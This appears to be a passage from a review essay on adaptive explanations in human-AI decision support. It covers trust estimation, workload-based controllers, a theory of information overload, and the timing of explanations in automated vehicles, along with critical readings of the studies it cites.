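Suppose counter-explanations reduce acceptance of wrong advice by 14 points, as they did with LLaMA-3.1. With the AI that is right 71% of the time, counter-explanations would improve decisions if acceptance of right advice fell by less than about 11 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time and its users 67%, it would be right in about 90% of their disagreements, and a 1.5-point fall in acceptance of right advice would cancel the benefit. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and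 suggest comparing trust with trustworthiness in future rules.

They also treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. A company that makes an assistant for doctors might worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable if a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis. It could then give over-reliance more weight and start the counter-explanations at a lower level of trust.

Participants in these experiments always learned the correct answer, but few users of real products do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned. With feedback after each conversation, people followed consistently accurate models 67% of the time and consistently wrong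 ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the accurate models 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%.

Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. So in a product without feedback, trust may rarely drop low enough to trigger a supporting explanation, and a high trust rating may be weak evidence that the advice has been good.

### Estimating trust without asking

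Asking people to rate their trust did not seem to distort their choices. On science questions, accuracy in disagreements was 61.9% among people who gave ratings and 60.2% among those who did not. But most products don't ask for a rating after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session. They set up five estimators using 45 sessions and tested them on another 30, which contained 900 problems.

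Two of the estimators keep a running score that starts at zero:

new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly past outcomes lose weight in the score. With r at 0.3, three right answers in a row raise the score to 0.66, and one mistake then lowers it to 0.16. The second version also multiplies the outcome by the AI's stated confidence, so that a mistake made with high confidence counts for more.

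| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Running score of AI's outcomes | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| Running score weighted by AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Linear regression predicting changes in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

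F1 combines two measures of a detector. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

No estimator had an F1 score above 0.5 for either low or high trust. A detector of low trust with 50% precision and recall would miss half the moments when a supporting explanation might help, and half the explanations it triggered would go to people whose trust was not low. A score of 0.5 may also reflect little skill. If trust were low a third of the time, a system that always predicted low trust would have a precision of one-third and a recall of 100%, which also gives an F1 of 0.5.

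The regression model had the highest correlation with reported trust but was poor at detecting high trust. The rule depends on detecting when trust crosses a threshold, which is evidently harder than following its general rise and fall.

The first four estimators also require data on whether the AI was right, and a product that had this data could correct the answer instead of adjusting the explanation. These estimators leave out the two signals in the armour model, which are whether the user accepted the advice and how long the decision took, so the poor scores don't show that trust can't be inferred from behaviour. But all the benefits Srinivasan and Thomason found came from adapting to self-reported trust, and they did not test the rule with any of the estimates.

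### Systems that infer trust or reliance

An older approach looks for over-reliance in people's behavior. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable depending on the weather. Their system monitored when people relied on the automatic inspection and displayed a cue when that reliance seemed inappropriate. The system has to estimate the drone's reliability in the current conditions, but it doesn't need users to report their trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how likely the user is to rely on the machine with and without a cue and uses the difference to decide whether to show one.

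The chatbot testbed by Ding and colleagues tracks the gap between trust and trustworthiness. It infers trust mainly from whether people accept its answers and gives less weight to their ratings. When it detected over-trust, it warned users to check the output carefully. When shown alone, this warning left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions.

When users over-trusted the machine, explanations that added information narrowed the gap in only one of four cases and raised the user's estimated trust in three. This fits Srinivasan and Thomason's choice to give trusting users counter-explanations instead. Correcting a flawed answer narrowed the gap all six times because it raised the machine's score. But hidden human operators chose when to intervene, and there were only 15 participants, so these counts can't establish what caused the changes.

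Ding and colleagues also had trouble setting thresholds. They used gaps of 0.06 to 0.08, but the typical gap was about 0.15, so the testbed would have triggered interventions on 103 of 144 steps. They set the smallest threshold for legal tasks to make the system most sensitive there, yet those tasks would have triggered the fewest interventions because their gaps were smaller.

Other researchers have language models judge trust from a conversation. Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues* describes VizTrust, in which several models score each turn for signs that the user finds the chatbot competent, benevolent, honest and predictable. A dashboard shows designers where the scores rose or fell so they can revise the chatbot. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge how much a user would trust an agent, based on a log that includes a simulated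 user's responses. Neither uses these judgments to choose an explanation during the conversation.

A conversation may also contain too little evidence for such a judgement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that chat records show what users say next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. For example, someone who stops replying may have accepted the answer or given up on it.

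Mouse and keyboard activity can show some of what the text leaves out. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who accepted less of the false information read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. Those who accepted more often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. A system that took their questions as a sign of low trust might have shown them an explanation supporting that false information.

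Liu and colleagues present these patterns as a first step towards detecting over-reliance as it happens. They haven't yet tested a chatbot that responds to the patterns.

*Trust-Adaptive Intelligent Explanations in LLM-based Data Assistants*, a University of Passau call for a master's thesis, proposes a direct follow-up to the threshold experiments. In a randomised online experiment, people would analyse data with a language model. The experiment would compare explanations that depend on trust with explanations that don't, and users would still report their trust themselves.

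## Adapting the display to workload alone

Trust is hard to infer from behaviour, as the poor scores of Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators showed. Some designers leave trust out and adapt only to mental load. Researchers have tested two such systems with people. One held back requests for help, and the other changed how much people had to remember. Both helped, though neither adjusted an explanation.

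### Heart signals and requests from drones

In *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction* (Singh, Roy and Chanel, 2022), 13 people without piloting experience flew a simulated aircraft while working with a team of drones. They had to hold the heading that air traffic control read out and stay clear of restricted zones. When a drone sent a request, they searched nine greyscale images for a person. They also had to memorise the drones' radio channels and enter them on a tablet. The experimenters varied the difficulty in five-minute blocks by changing the number of channels and how close the restricted zones were to the flight path.

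A wearable sensor recorded each participant's heartbeat. Every six seconds, a classifier labelled workload as low or high from the heart rate and its variability (how much the time between beats varies). Variability tends to fall as workload rises. Singh and colleagues built the classifier with data from 14 people in an earlier study. It recognised low workload 63.6% of the time and high workload 65.8%.

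These labels are weak evidence. A "high" label multiplies the odds of high workload by only 1.8 (0.658 ÷ 0.364), whereas a single disagreement multiplied the odds of low trust by 47 in the armour model. A POMDP can compensate by combining many labels. If each label's errors were independent, five "high" labels in a row would raise the probability of high workload from 50% to about 95%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because someone whose heart behaves differently from those of the earlier study's participants could get the wrong label for minutes at a time. Calibrating the classifier to each user would not easily correct this, since classifiers in that study that learned from the start of a session generally did no better than chance by the end.

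Every six seconds, the controller could let all requests through or hold back image requests, radio requests, or both. Its design was based on the assumption that the drones could manage without the pilot. It used the workload estimate, the pilot's current score and which requests were pending. Its reward was the average score that earlier pilots had achieved in the same situation, with a penalty when a pilot had several jobs, high workload and a low score.

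Each participant flew one mission with the controller and one in which every request arrived immediately. With the controller, they reported less workload, especially in the difficult blocks, and less effort and frustration. They also held their heading better. But their overall score, which included the image and radio tasks, did not improve significantly, and their heart rate and its variability did not change significantly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the unchanged heart signals show people stayed engaged. The result could also mean that the controller did not reduce workload as measured by the signals it used to detect it.

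People would probably report less workload when they have fewer requests to answer. The experiment can't show whether the heart signals helped, because it had no mission in which the system held back the same number of requests at random. Singh and colleagues also didn't measure how well the drones did the work they kept, and leave the performance of the whole team to future research.

### Adjusting how much a person must remember

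The system in *Balancing the Mental Load* (Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, 2026) inferred a person's working memory capacity, the number of items they could hold in mind, from their right and wrong answers, without bodily sensors. On each of 12 trials in a game about defusing a bomb, an agent chose a list of three to ten wires for the player to remember. The last six trials added pressure with a red timer and the chance to win $3 by working faster without losing accuracy.

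The POMDP's hidden state was the player's current capacity. The agent earned 100 points for matching the number of wires to it, lost 50 for giving too many and lost 10 for giving too few. Based on research on memory, the model assumed that capacity would grow in the first five trials as players learned the task, drop under pressure at the sixth and decline from fatigue after the eighth. A second version adjusted these assumptions using data from earlier players.

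The experiment compared both versions with a simple rule that added a wire after each right answer and removed one after two wrong answers in a row. Forty players used each method. Players gave significantly more right answers with either POMDP than with the simple rule, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly between the three methods. With the first version, they also rated fewer trials difficult (282 of 480, compared with 319 under the simple rule), and the pressure affected their stress ratings less. Fitting the model to data did not improve the results further.

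The benefit appeared only later in the session. The regression that van Sinttruije and colleagues report implies these chances of a right answer:

| Method | Trial 1 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 75% | 34% |
| POMDP based on theory | 41% | 83% |
| POMDP adjusted to data | 57% | 70% |

Part of the decline under the simple rule comes from the rule's design. At a given list length, the rule is equally likely to add or remove a wire only when the player has a 50% chance of failing twice in a row. If p is the chance of a right answer, that means (1 − p)² = 0.5, so p is about 29%. The rule therefore pushes players towards lists they usually get wrong, which is useful for finding the limit of someone's memory but bad for avoiding mistakes. A fairer comparison would be a rule that aims for 80% right answers.

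This controller and the drone controller also benefited from assumptions that fit the experimenters' timetable. The wire agent's model included a drop in capacity close to when the pressure began. The drone controller assumed a 1 in 50 chance that workload would change at each six-second step, which averages one change every five minutes and so matches the five-minute blocks. In an actual emergency, an operator's workload does not change on a set timetable.

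The wire game does test a system that changes how much information it gives. But players had to remember that information, so a shorter list always made the task easier. An explanation can also save the user work, and neither experiment included that possibility.

### A theory of declining control

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose a mathematical theory of when explanations overload users. They model the user's sense of control over decisions instead of trust, because they believe overload does harm even when people trust the AI. In their account, explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory, and users give up on the AI when their sense of control falls to a certain limit.

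The sense of control, A, fluctuates at random around a trend. Its average rate of growth depends on the information level, I:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

μ₀ is the rate at which the sense of control grows without any information. The β term lowers this rate in proportion to the amount of information, and the γ term lowers it increasingly steeply at high levels. Margondai and Mouloua set μ₀ = 0.10, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, on an information scale from 0 to 5. With these values, the rate reaches zero at I ≈ 1.53, and above that level the sense of control declines on average.

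Suppose a user's sense of control starts at A = 1, and one unit of time is ten minutes, as in the paper. At information level 1, the rate is 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, so after half an hour the average sense of control is e^(0.04 × 3), or about 1.13. At level 4, the rate is 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.16 = −0.26, and the average falls to e^(−0.26 × 3), or about 0.46, in the same time. Someone who can hold four items in mind would give up when their sense of control fell to 0.5, which at level 4 would take about 25 minutes on average. With a capacity of two items it would take about 13 minutes, and with six about 43.

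Under the recommended policy, the system gives the user information while their sense of control is high and they have received little so far, and stops when their sense of control is low and information has built up. The system can't take information back, because in the model information only accumulates, apart from random variation.

In simulations, this policy achieved a decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for maximum information and 4.1 for none. But 47% of simulated users gave up, compared with 96% with maximum information and 10% with none. Margondai and Mouloua did not compare the policy with a fixed moderate level of information, the obvious alternative if the best amount lies between the extremes.

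These results come entirely from simulated users that followed the theory's own equations, so their agreement with the theory's predictions checks the calculations but provides no evidence about people. Margondai and Mouloua report that an experiment testing four of their five predictions is under way.

Some of the published figures also don't follow from the equations. Without information, the average sense of control should reach e^(0.10 × 10), or 2.72, by the end of a 100-minute session, but the paper gives 1.27. Decision quality is supposed to be

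Q(I) = 10 × I × e^(−0.04 × I²)

which peaks at a level of about 3.5, whereas the paper reports a peak at 2. The reported cut-off for giving information, about 3.2 − 1.5A, is lower for users with a greater sense of control. They would therefore stop receiving information sooner, although the paper claims that they can tolerate more.

### What the cited studies measured

The theory starts from the puzzle that explanations sometimes help and sometimes harm, but several of the studies cited as evidence of this measured something else. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) compared five kinds of machine-learning algorithm on how well they performed and how explainable people found them. Margondai and Mouloua cite it instead as finding that, for physicians, explanations of a whole model took high effort and gave 55% performance,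 while explanations of single predictions took little effort and gave 81–87%.

In the 2022 journal version of *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, by Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, "performance" means the algorithm's accuracy, and the participating medical students only rated the explanations. *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) is a closer match for the claim. It measured the mental effort, performance and speed of 271 prospective physicians working with COVID-19 X-rays. The type of explanation strongly affected all three, and explanations of single predictions did best on a combined measure. These results support choosing the right kind of explanation, but they don't show that people's sense of control declines as explanations accumulate.

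Margondai and Mouloua also cite *To Trust or to Think* as evidence that performance rises with information and then falls as people become overwhelmed (an inverted U). That experiment, with 199 participants, did not compare increasing amounts of information. Participants rated the task less demanding with an AI's explained suggestions than without any AI (2.86 against 3.66 on a five-point scale).

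These errors affect the numbers in the theory, because Margondai and Mouloua chose β and γ to reproduce the supposed inverted U. The threshold of 1.53 therefore has no experimental basis. To support the size of the random fluctuations, they cite variation in people's ratings of control, but their source is a literature review about patients who misjudge whether they caused an action (Rossetti, Mariano and colleagues, 2024, *Sense of agency in schizophrenia*).

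### Whether less information reduces the load

Under this theory, a system should withhold information from an overloaded user. The armour controller often does the opposite, switching from the bare report to the sensor bar when workload is probably high, because in its model too little information also keeps workload high.

The theory can't represent this effect, because every increase in I lowers the growth rate. It has no term for the effort of deciding with too little information. Changing the sign of β would add such a term, since the first pieces of information would then increase the sense of control. With the other values unchanged, the best level would be 2.5, and the sense of control would not decline on average anywhere on the scale. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a little information increases or reduces effort.

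There is some evidence that explanations save effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked on optimisation problems with and without explanations of an algorithm's suggestions. All three explanation formats reduced reported mental demand, and effort also fell. Practice may have contributed if the part without explanations came first. The comparison also doesn't show how further explanation affects people who already have some.

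The armour result is uncertain too, because it rests on response times alone. To settle the question, an experiment would have to control workload directly. For example, participants could do the armour task while remembering either two digits or seven, as the display switched at random among the bare report, the sensor bar and the thermal images. The experimenters would record mistakes in recalling the digits, ratings of effort and control, and the quality of decisions.

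When people have seven digits to remember, the theory predicts that strain is lowest with the bare report and rises with each addition, while the armour model predicts that it is lowest with the sensor bar. Both allow that the images may cause more strain than the bar, so an experiment that compared only the least and most information could not distinguish them. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) offers a model for testing intermediate amounts of information, as it measured clinicians' mental demand and stress with no explanation and with increasingly detailed ones.

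The theory also predicts a gradual decline, so some participants should keep the same display for at least 40 minutes and be free to stop using the robot. If the images wear people down, their sense of control should keep falling and more of them should stop using the robot. Neither trend should appear if reading the images only takes a few seconds of effort at each building.

### Proposals for emergency teams and remote ships

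*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several bodily signals to adjust explanations for emergency teams, whose members may have to work with an unfamiliar AI immediately. Brain activity and pupil size would indicate workload, heart and skin signals would indicate stress, and the face, gaze and voice would indicate emotion. The system would combine these with the AI's recent performance to estimate trust, then adjust each explanation's timing, length, detail and format (speech, text or pictures).

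In one example, a drone operator is under heavy stress, so the system replaces frequent updates with a short spoken message that the path is clear and certainty is high. This could help if the message is correct, but otherwise the operator gets a confident assurance when they are least able to check it.

The proposed rules also mix up workload and trust. One sets trust to low whenever workload is high or emotion is negative, so it would classify a busy operator who trusts the drone as distrustful. The drone example treats high heart rate variability as a sign of strain, but Singh and colleagues found that variability fell under high workload. Fernando and colleagues have not built the system and leave testing it in simulated emergencies to future work.

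Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, make a similar proposal for people who supervise autonomous ships from shore. They reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe human actions cluster around emergencies and handovers of control. Their system would estimate the operator's state in real time and use it to decide what to explain and when, so that the operator can take over sooner without being overloaded. The system is still a proposal, though some parts of it exist. The European project MUNIN, for example, produced findings on estimating the workload of remote ship operators.

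## Whether to explain before or after the automated action

The controller that Singh and colleagues tested changed only when the drones' requests reached the pilot. A system can similarly adjust when it gives explanations, as well as how much they include.

Suppose a car is about to brake for a lorry that has stopped round a bend. If it explains beforehand, the driver can prepare, or object if the car is wrong. If it explains while braking, the driver has to listen and watch the road at the same time. If it explains afterwards, the driver has time to learn what the car reacts to, and perhaps to correct a mistaken idea of how it works, but can no longer prevent an error.

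### How long a message takes

At 150 words a minute, a 20-word spoken message lasts 8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 111 metres in that time, and one at 110 km/h covers about 244. To finish such a message before acting, the car has to select its action at least that far ahead, which it can't do when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

The driver also needs time to respond. Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, had 17 people play a game in which they steered to collect coins of the colour named on the screen. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond. If a driver needed as long after a 20-word message, the message and response together would take about 10.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 147 metres. With a two-word message, they would take 3.4 seconds and the car would travel 47 metres.

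Bairy and colleagues treat their result as support for an earlier model, which predicted that 3 seconds was the best lead time. But they did not vary the lead time, so the game can't show which is best. The average response time was also 2.58 seconds, so many responses may have taken longer than 3 seconds.

### Saying what the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared short messages in a driving simulator. Sixty-four students drove a car that braked by itself when an obstacle suddenly appeared. About a second before the braking, they heard one of three messages or none:

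- "Car is braking" (what the car is doing)
- "Obstacle ahead" (why)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both)

Students felt best when they heard only the reason for the car's action and worst when they also heard what the car was doing. But those who heard both drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only what the car was doing. Hearing only the reason made no difference to this measure compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave everything to the car. They recommend giving both parts in critical situations and only the reason otherwise.

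They attribute the bad feelings about the full message to overload, but they did not measure workload, and timing could also be responsible. At 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and would end before the braking began, while the full message takes 2.8 seconds and would continue well into the braking. The safety result is also uncertain because it was the only significant difference among six measures of driving.

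### Before, after or with permission

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, varied the timing directly. Each of 32 people took four simulated drives in a fully automated car, with three unexpected events per drive:

- In one drive, the car explained nothing.
- In another, it explained each action 7 seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
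- In a third, it explained within a second after acting, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- In the fourth, it asked for approval first, for example "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

People gave the car higher trust ratings when it explained its actions in advance than in any of the other drives. Explanations did not raise trust when Du and colleagues compared the drive without any to the average of the drives with explanations before and after the action. When people ranked the four drives by trust, asking permission did about as well as explaining in advance. But they rated the car as less intelligent when it asked permission than when it explained in advance.

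Neither anxiety nor workload differed significantly between the drives. Average workload was only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so an explanation could not have reduced it much. The participants did not have to watch the road and could not take over, so the experiment can't show how an advance explanation affects a busy driver who may need to act on it.

Each drive also had its own set of events, so the drives differed in more than the timing of the explanations. In the drive with late explanations, the car changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly, whereas in the drive with advance explanations it slowed down behind an oversized vehicle. Some of the difference in trust could come from how alarming these events were. Rotating the same events through all four drives would solve this problem.

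An earlier paper from the same laboratory, Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, gives preliminary averages for eight people in the same four conditions:

| Explanation | Trust (1 to 7) | Anxiety | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 3.1 | 20.3 |
| Before | 5.9 | 2.9 | 16.6 |
| After | 5.6 | 2.8 | 19.3 |
| Before, with permission | 5.6 | 2.6 | 25.6 |

None of these differences was significant. The eight people may also be among the later 32, so the two papers can't be counted as independent evidence. Bairy and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that timing affects workload, although neither found a significant effect on it.

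Du and colleagues say their result explains why earlier studies disagreed. Explanations given before the action had increased trust or acceptance, but in a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, explanations given after a request to take over did not significantly increase trust. The later explanations did improve people's sense of understanding the system and why it had made the request. One would expect a late explanation to have this benefit, which a trust rating alone would not measure.

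The car in Du's experiment always behaved sensibly, so higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated either. An advance explanation could also expose a mistake before the car acts. If the car announces an oversized vehicle on an empty road, the driver has a reason to doubt it. Testing this would require a car that sometimes gets the situation wrong. In a 2024 experiment on AI systems described by Bairy and colleagues, explanations before an action helped people anticipate bias, explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened, and giving both calibrated trust most accurately.

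Explaining 7 seconds ahead is also demanding, since at 50 km/h the car needs information about an event 97 metres away. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that advance explanations will depend on cars having better information about road and traffic conditions.

### Waiting, or saying nothing

Some messages can wait until the passenger is free. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested this with 41 people who rode as passengers in a virtual self-driving car. On one set of rides, the car spoke as soon as each event began. On the other, it followed a selective rule that spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7. The table gives the immediate message first and the selective rule second:

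| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective rule | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
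| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Delaying a message made it less of an interruption without significantly reducing its usefulness. Giving no message also reduced interruption but was clearly less useful, even when passengers could see the event for themselves. Some passengers said they wanted confirmation that the car had noticed it too.

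Ratings for the emergency vehicle message suggest how much these ratings can shift for other reasons. The message and its timing were identical on both sets of rides, yet passengers rated it about half a point more interrupting under the selective rule, perhaps because they had become used to a quieter car. Ratings for the other events fell by much more, 1.5 to 2.3 points.

Average trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was almost the same under both rules (4.95 and 4.96). But the more passengers trusted automated vehicles before the ride, the more appropriate they found the selective rule compared with always speaking immediately (r = 0.79). If the relationship is a straight line, the published figures imply that passengers whose initial trust was below about 2.8 on the seven-point scale would prefer a car that always spoke immediately. A system could therefore ask one question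 about trust before the ride and use the answer to decide how readily to stay silent, without estimating trust from moment to moment.

Traffic risk could also set the timing. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) compared constant visual explanations with explanations only in risky situations, using real vehicles on the road. They conclude that estimated risk could determine when explanations appear, particularly for passengers overwhelmed with information. That would keep the display clear on an empty road, but it would concentrate explanations in the moments when someone supervising the car has the most to watch.

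### Advice before or after one's own judgment

A decision aid can give its advice before or after the person has formed a judgment. Advice that comes first can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research on the two orders. People decide faster and more confidently when the advice comes first, but they anchor on it more. When they must make a provisional decision before seeing the advice, they rely less on wrong advice, but experts also make less use of advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

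*Who Goes First?* (2022) found the same reduction in reliance on wrong advice in clinical imaging. It also points out that reopening a finished analysis when the advice arrives takes extra effort. It describes an earlier study by Green and Chen, in which asking for a provisional prediction improved overall performance only slightly.

We would expect a small overall improvement if people become more resistant to all advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that judging first lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and of right advice by 10, and that there are only two possible answers. Accuracy would then rise by 2.5 points if the AI is right half the time, fall by almost 4 if it is right 75% of the time, and not change if it is right 60% of the time.

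The best order can therefore vary from case to case. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes an interface that estimates how likely the person and the AI are each to be right. When the person is more likely to be right, the interface asks for their decision before showing the AI's. It adapts the timing to estimated accuracy rather than to trust or workload.

To measure anchoring, experimenters have to give people wrong advice that they have reason to believe. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants practised with an AI that was right 85% of the time. The experimenters then reversed some of its correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy in the test to 58.3%. They also varied how long participants had to decide. The paper notes that someone who often disagrees with the AI early in the test may no longer be anchored later. The strength of an anchor in such a test therefore depends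 partly on how many of the AI's mistakes people have already noticed.

Some kinds of explanation can also undo the benefit of deciding first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one the person had just made. People relied too much on the AI about as often as they did with ordinary one-sided explanations. The paper suggests that an argument aimed at someone's own decision is more persuasive, which may cancel the protection of deciding first.

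Deciding before seeing a recommendation does not guarantee learning either. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on urgent medical decisions, describes earlier research in which people learned nothing from recommendations that came after their own decision. They engaged more deeply when they got only an explanation and had to reach the conclusion themselves.

A provisional judgment also helps an adaptive system interpret agreement. If a searcher had chosen heavy armour before the armour robot recommended it, the robot should not count their agreement as a sign of trust. A change from light to heavy after the robot's report would be much better evidence. Asking for two choices at every building would take time, but the robot could do it occasionally to check its estimate.

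### Briefing and debriefing

Detailed explanations can come before or after the task. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, propose spreading them across training, a briefing before each mission, the mission itself and a debriefing afterwards. They argue that explanations during a demanding task take attention away from it, and that busy operators can't learn or remember much about how a system works.

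Their example is a military system for countering small drones. It proposes responses and can sometimes carry one out by itself, which confuses operators who don't know when it may do so. Training could cover the system's purpose, and a briefing could cover the rules for the coming mission. During the mission, the display could then show only the actions currently allowed and critical clarifications. In the debriefing, operators could review a surprising action and see which rule produced it.

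A briefing can also make later messages shorter. An instructor speaking at 150 words a minute can say 300 words in two minutes, enough to establish that "Obstacle ahead" always means the car is about to brake. Koo and colleagues recommend such abbreviations, whose meaning both sides have agreed on in advance. Bairy and colleagues did the same in their game, first explaining the rules in full and then showing only the name of a colour.

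This approach depends on people remembering the briefing, and it can't prepare them for a fault that nobody foresaw. A debriefing can cover such a fault, but it helps only if the person will use the system again, so it is less useful to someone taking a single robotaxi ride than to an operator who flies missions every week.

Barber and colleagues propose an experiment with six groups but report no results. One group would get detailed explanations in all four phases, one would get them in none, and each of the other four would get them in all but one. Comparing the groups would show how much each phase contributes to trust and reliance. The mission phase is the hardest to test, because removing too much information would leave people unable to do the task.

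### Letting workload set the moment

A system could use an estimate of the user's workload to decide when to delay an explanation. Bairy and Fränzle (2023) proposed a model for automated cars that predicts where a person's attention will go from four factors: how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how likely it is to offer new information, and how much that information matters. The model treats the car as a player choosing when to explain and the human as responding with certain probabilities. It calculates the timing that keeps workload lowest. In a later version, Bairy and Fränzle (2024) had the car explain only when an explanation would help.

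Bairy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested these timing strategies with users. Their coin game was a first step, but it measured how quickly people responded to a cue, and its timing did not depend on workload. Hamid and colleagues fixed their selective rule before the experiment, so the car in their study did not estimate workload either.

Keeping workload low can't be the only goal, because a message may lose value while the system waits. Suppose a warning about braking is worth 10 points now and 2 later, and news of a delayed arrival is worth 5 at either time. Interrupting subtracts 6 points if the person is busy and 1 if they are free, and they will certainly be free later. The car should give the warning immediately even if the person is busy, for a net gain of 4 points instead of 1. It should hold the news of the delay until later if there is any chance the person is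 busy now.

The car doesn't need a precise estimate of workload in either case. It would need one for a message that loses only some of its value if delayed, such as a notice that fog is affecting a camera. Suppose that notice is worth 10 points now and 7 later. If the other point values stay the same, waiting is better only if the chance that the person is busy exceeds 60%. If few messages are like this, a fixed rule based on the type of message may do almost as well as a live estimate.

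Workload signals can also be misleading. In the study by Hamid and colleagues, passengers watching the road showed greater pupil widening when the car stayed silent than when it spoke, although they rated silence as less of an interruption. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that passengers were still responding to the scene. A controller that treated wide pupils as overload could wrongly conclude that silence was increasing their workload.

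The closest test with a live estimate is still the drone experiment by Singh and colleagues. An equivalent experiment on explanations would compare delays based on estimated workload with delays set by a fixed rule like Hamid's and with equally frequent random delays. It would also have to include messages that require action and record whether people act in time.

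## Whether the system or the user should set the level

A car can wait for a quiet moment to show an explanation, or the driver can ask for one when ready. Similarly, the armour controller picks a display at every building, but a button could let the searcher call up the thermal images instead. Researchers have argued for decades over whether the system or the user should make such choices, mostly about switching automation on and off.

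### The case for each side

In 1988, Rouse argued for letting the machine start the change because a busy person may have no time to ask for information. Trust is another reason, since people who rely too much on a system mostly don't know it. A searcher who believes a wrong report of "no gunmen" has no reason to press a button for more evidence.

Deciding whether to ask also takes time. By the earlier calculation, the thermal images save about 2 seconds when the robot recommends light armour and nothing when it recommends heavy armour. If reading them takes 1 second, opening them only for light armour recommendations saves a net 1 second at half the buildings, or half a second per building on average. A searcher who must decide at every building whether to open them therefore gains only if the decision takes less than half a second. A display that opened them automatically with every light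 armour recommendation would avoid the decision.

However, users know things the system can only guess. A searcher knows whether they can read thermal images, and whether they are hesitating out of doubt or because someone is talking to them. The system has to infer these things from signals such as response time, and the estimators that Srinivasan and Thomason tested were poor at detecting even very high or very low trust.

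Users who control the display also aren't surprised when it changes. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) report in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* that critics of adaptive interfaces argue unpredictable changes disorient people. In their experiment, people were much more satisfied when the adaptation was more predictable and more accurate. Some of the objection is therefore to bad adaptation, such as the armour controller's rapid switching between displays, which a better rule could reduce without giving the user control.

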